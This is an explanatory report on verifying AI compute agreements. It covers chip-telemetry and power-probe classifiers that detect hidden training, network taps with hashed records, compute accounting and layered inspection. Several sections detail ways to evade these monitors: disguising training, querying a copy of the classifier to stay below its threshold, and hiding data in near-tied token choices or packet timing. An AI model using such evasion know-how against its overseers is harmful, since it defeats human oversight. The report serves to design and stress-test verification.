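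The difference affects what a cap can do about secret chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater has an uncapped server outside the data centre to collect and average the pods' work. Even with that server, declared chips in capped pods would add little to a secret pretraining run if the cap is low enough. Chips that inspectors have never found have no cap, so their owners can connect them however they like.

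## Checking what a data centre computes from its network traffic

Some companies need fast links for legitimate work and can't accept a cap on them. A verifier could instead leave the links uncapped and try to find out what the chips are computing. It could use three kinds of evidence, and the most informative kind also puts the most secrets at risk.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Secrets at risk | How an operator could falsify it |
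|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and timing of traffic | Whether chips exchange enough data for ordinary training | Few, mainly how busy the site is | Use low-communication training, or alter a software meter |
| Chip measurements, such as power and memory use | Whether a chip is probably training a model | Few at one reading per second, more at high sampling rates | Mix training with permitted work, or forge readings that pass through its own software |
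| Content of the traffic | Which model ran, on what input, and what it produced | Nearly everything, unless the verifier receives only fingerprints of the data | Send data around the recording device, or hide it in legitimate output |

Traffic volume is the weakest of the three, because anyone hiding a training run would choose a method that sends less data. Volume also can't distinguish an approved model from a banned one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that power and bandwidth meters added to existing hardware likewise can't show what the chips are computing.

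### Recognising training from chip measurements

Workload classification means working out from measurements whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine values that NVIDIA chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, and they disguised the training in 421 of those.

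A program that learned from these recordings distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time. It was also at least 99% accurate on an unfamiliar type of chip after learning from eight others.

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, and so about three times as much energy, which makes it hard to hide. But an operator can keep the chip's power draw no higher than it would be when serving customers by training on fewer tokens per second. The classifier therefore also uses how the measurements vary over time.

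About 3% of the permitted work set off a false alarm. At a site with 10,000 chips and no illegal training, around 300 chips would be falsely flagged at any moment. A regulator could reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more real training. An alarm can justify a closer look but isn't proof of a violation.

### When the operator tries to deceive the classifier

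Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier and retraining it on the results. They disguised training by slowing the chips' clocks, imitating cryptocurrency mining, and mixing in up to 20 times as much inference. Before any retraining, the classifier caught between 6% and 96% of the first round's disguised training, depending on the method. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been retrained on.

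A real evader would invent a new way to disguise training, so the more useful test leaves one evasion method out of the classifier's retraining and checks whether the classifier still detects it. The classifier detected the omitted method 95.2% of the time on average, and at least 99.6% of the time when the disguised training used several chips.

In the last round, the evader could study the classifier. In one method, the evader ran a copy of it and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Such attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After being retrained on some of them, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari treat access to the classifier as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen it. Under a treaty, such access could be normal, because a government would probably insist on inspecting any software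 that monitors its chips.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A company renting chips from a cloud provider can't easily forge the readings, because the provider controls the machines. The classifier could therefore help providers notice customers who split a training run between several data centres. But an operator who owns the chips can report false numbers. To prevent this, the chips would need a protected way to read the values, a secret key to sign them, and a check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

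The verifier can avoid this problem by using its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe like Kimpson's on an NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. They then disguised training in four ways:

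- They split the parameter update into small pieces.
- They slowed the chip down.
- They mixed training with inference.
- They mixed inference with LoRA fine-tuning.

The classifier caught at least 99% of the training in the first three cases, even when its own training data included no examples of that disguise. It missed LoRA more often, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for a short, deep dip in power during the update. They designed the rule for this disguise, so its success is weak evidence about disguises that nobody has tried.

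Disguising training also slows it down, by between 28% and 69% in these tests. With a 69% slowdown, a run would need about 3.2 times as many chip-hours. Rahman and Tajdari think such slowdowns make evasion uneconomic for the largest runs. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic, and warned in 2024 that making training 20% slower might be enough to fool simple measurements, and that the operators they had in mind could tolerate this. A government that badly wanted a secret model might well pay three times the normal price.

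A probe this fast could be a security risk. Other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its parameters. But Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a verifier could use a slower probe that captures less.

Nobody has shown that these methods work at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power use of a whole data centre as one large training run on top of many smaller jobs. The large run's steps repeat at a steady frequency that a verifier could look for, but the smaller jobs have frequencies in the same range.

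Ansari warns that training and inference may come to look more alike, and that the distinction may matter less as developers get better results by using more computation during inference. Even a perfect classifier could only tell the two apart. To enforce a rule about which models a company may run, or for what purpose, the verifier needs the content of the traffic.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

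A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that an inspector can examine it. Taps are an established technology. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to record the traffic on its trading network.

No AI company would hand a rival government a copy of its models and its customers' conversations. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to check the traffic without doing so. Cankaya works at MIRI and calls the design a working draft. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Any change to the data changes its hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. The check goes like this:

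1. The prover declares what its chips are doing. It keeps all the data that crosses the tapped cables, together with a list of what each part is.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier. The prover can no longer change its records without the verifier noticing.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to put the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
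4. Machines in the room check that the data fits the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. If everything matches, only that verdict leaves the room.

If the prover can't produce the data, it fails the check immediately. If the outputs differ, the cause may be a lie or a technical fault, so both sides have to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

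Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The sealed room holds at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless the sets agree. The powerful chips that repeat the work never receive the claimed output, so they can't copy it. The prover can also watch what the tap sends out, because a glass splitter on the cable gives it a copy of the light signal.

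Random checks work well even at a huge site. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The result doesn't depend on the total number of records. A verifier that checked 100 records a day would reach 3,000 in a month. But random checks are good only at finding repeated cheating, and a single forbidden use among millions of conversations would almost certainly go undetected.

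The verifier can check training in the same way, by repeating a few steps from a saved copy of the model. One DeepSeek-V3 training step took 20 seconds on 2,048 chips, so 256 similar chips could repeat it in under three minutes. Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In one demonstration, proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one A100 chip. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take 28 A100s a day.

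### Where to put the taps

The cheapest place to tap the traffic is the edge of the data centre, where a few cables carry prompts in and answers out. In an earlier research note, published under the name nacicankaya, Cankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site.

Taps at the edge are meant to stop the prover from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building, but they can't prevent the run itself. To see the training, the verifier would have to tap the cables between the chips, which carry gradients and intermediate results, or those to the storage system, which carry training data and saved models. The research note puts the cost of taps on the links between large groups of chips at about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost. These taps would record random samples, because the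 links carry too much data to capture in full. Tapping a glass fibre takes only a splitter, but tapping the copper cables inside racks takes new electronics and the cooperation of equipment makers.

Like an interconnect cap, the method also relies on physical inspection, because a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the taps.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Re-running a model doesn't always give the same output, because chips round every number they compute and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware,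 the software and how many requests they process together. Occasionally, two possible next words are almost equally likely, and a rounding difference determines which one the model picks.

If a verifier allows for such differences, a dishonest prover could hide a message in ordinary answers by deliberately choosing between words that are almost equally likely. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way, even with the best current checks. If 200,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

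Data hidden in the answers sent to customers might also be enough for training across sites. With compressed exchanges every 500 steps, a copy of a 671-billion-parameter model needs to send about 14 Mbit/s. If half the chips served customers and the other half trained in secret, the answers could carry 20 Mbit/s of hidden data. That figure is a worst case, which assumes that the prover manipulates every answer and has someone outside to collect the data.

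One of two ways to deal with the differences is to use a check that tolerates them, such as DiFR, a statistical check developed by Karvonen and colleagues (2025). As Cankaya describes it, the verifier gives the model the complete answer to read at once, which is much faster than writing it again word by word. The check can then show with high confidence whether the declared model produced the answer and whether the company secretly used a less precise version.

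The other way is to remove the differences. If the prover records its hardware, software, model version, division of work and batch sizes, the verifier can repeat the additions in the same order and get exactly the same result. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so there is little extra to record. Cankaya has written a program that does this for a 4-billion-parameter model. Cankaya and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, which in 2026 released software that gives identical results every time, apparently with little loss of speed. If large companies adopt such software, this limit may largely disappear.

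### What engineers have built

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that combines the tap with protection against other hidden messages. A cheat could encode information in the timing of data packets or in unused fields of their headers. The device therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the unused fields with random numbers, which both sides help generate so that neither can control them. Much smaller leaks remain. For example, faking hardware failures in the middle of answers would leak about 1,000 bits a day.

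The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have only simulated it in software, at 39 Mbit/s, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbit/s. But other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at that higher speed.

According to MIRI, Ulyssean built a prototype with physical taps in 2025, and Amodo Design built one in 2026. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of the whole method, with taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including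 failures.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Checking the records can show that the declared work is genuine, but chips could also do work that appears in no record. Compute accounting deals with this by adding up the chip-hours used by all the confirmed work and comparing the total with the chip-hours the site had available. If too few are left for a forbidden run, the verifier doesn't need to know how they were used.

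Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days, they provide 216 million chip-hours. The company declares 150 million for serving customers, 40 million for approved research and 15 million for idle or broken chips. The verifier re-runs samples to confirm the work and uses power meters to confirm the idle time. That leaves 11 million chip-hours, or 5%, unexplained.

At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved, 11 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81 million chip-hours, so the verifier can rule one out. The verifier can't rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, because that would take only 0.8 million chip-hours. To rule that out, the verifier would have to explain all but 0.4% of the site's chip time.

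The company could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If it declared 150 million chip-hours for serving customers but needed only 135 million, it could use the other 15 million for secret training. To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to overstate the work by 70 million chip-hours, nearly half of what it declared. The verifier therefore needs a good estimate of how fast the work should run, but even a rough estimate would be enough to expose an overstatement that large.

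The verifier also has to add up the unexplained chip time across sites. Eight sites like this one would have 88 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the larger run if the losses from low-communication training are ignored. The company would still have to send the updates between sites without the network taps revealing them.

Memory checks can narrow the gap further. The verifier fills all the free memory with random data and later asks for random pieces of it, which the machines must return within a very short time. If the memory is full, there is no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes and filling its disks takes hours.

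### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these methods with others in six largely independent layers, so an operator who defeats one may still be caught by another. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months and assume that governments will try to cheat.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
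|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Governments may not trust the chip makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers re-run samples and check that the totals add up | The analysis is unsolved and needs trusted computers |
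| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. The three technical layers are further from ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until research makes substantial progress. The team found a plausible solution to every problem it identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attack.

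*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Its "digital perimeter", which records the traffic crossing a cluster's boundary, is one of the ideas behind the device Cankaya and colleagues designed.

Experts disagree about when verification built into hardware could be ready for use between governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never. Network taps at the edge of a data centre may be ready sooner because they use existing parts and require no changes to the AI chips.

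### Chips that nobody has declared

Taps, sensors and compute accounting work only at sites the verifier knows about. In a LessWrong discussion of Cankaya's draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader pointed out that a government and its companies could build a secret data centre together. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but left it out of the design's scope, and thinks the solutions are more political than technical.

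Better checks at declared data centres would give a cheat more reason to build a secret one. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe could expose such a site without access to its chips: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.
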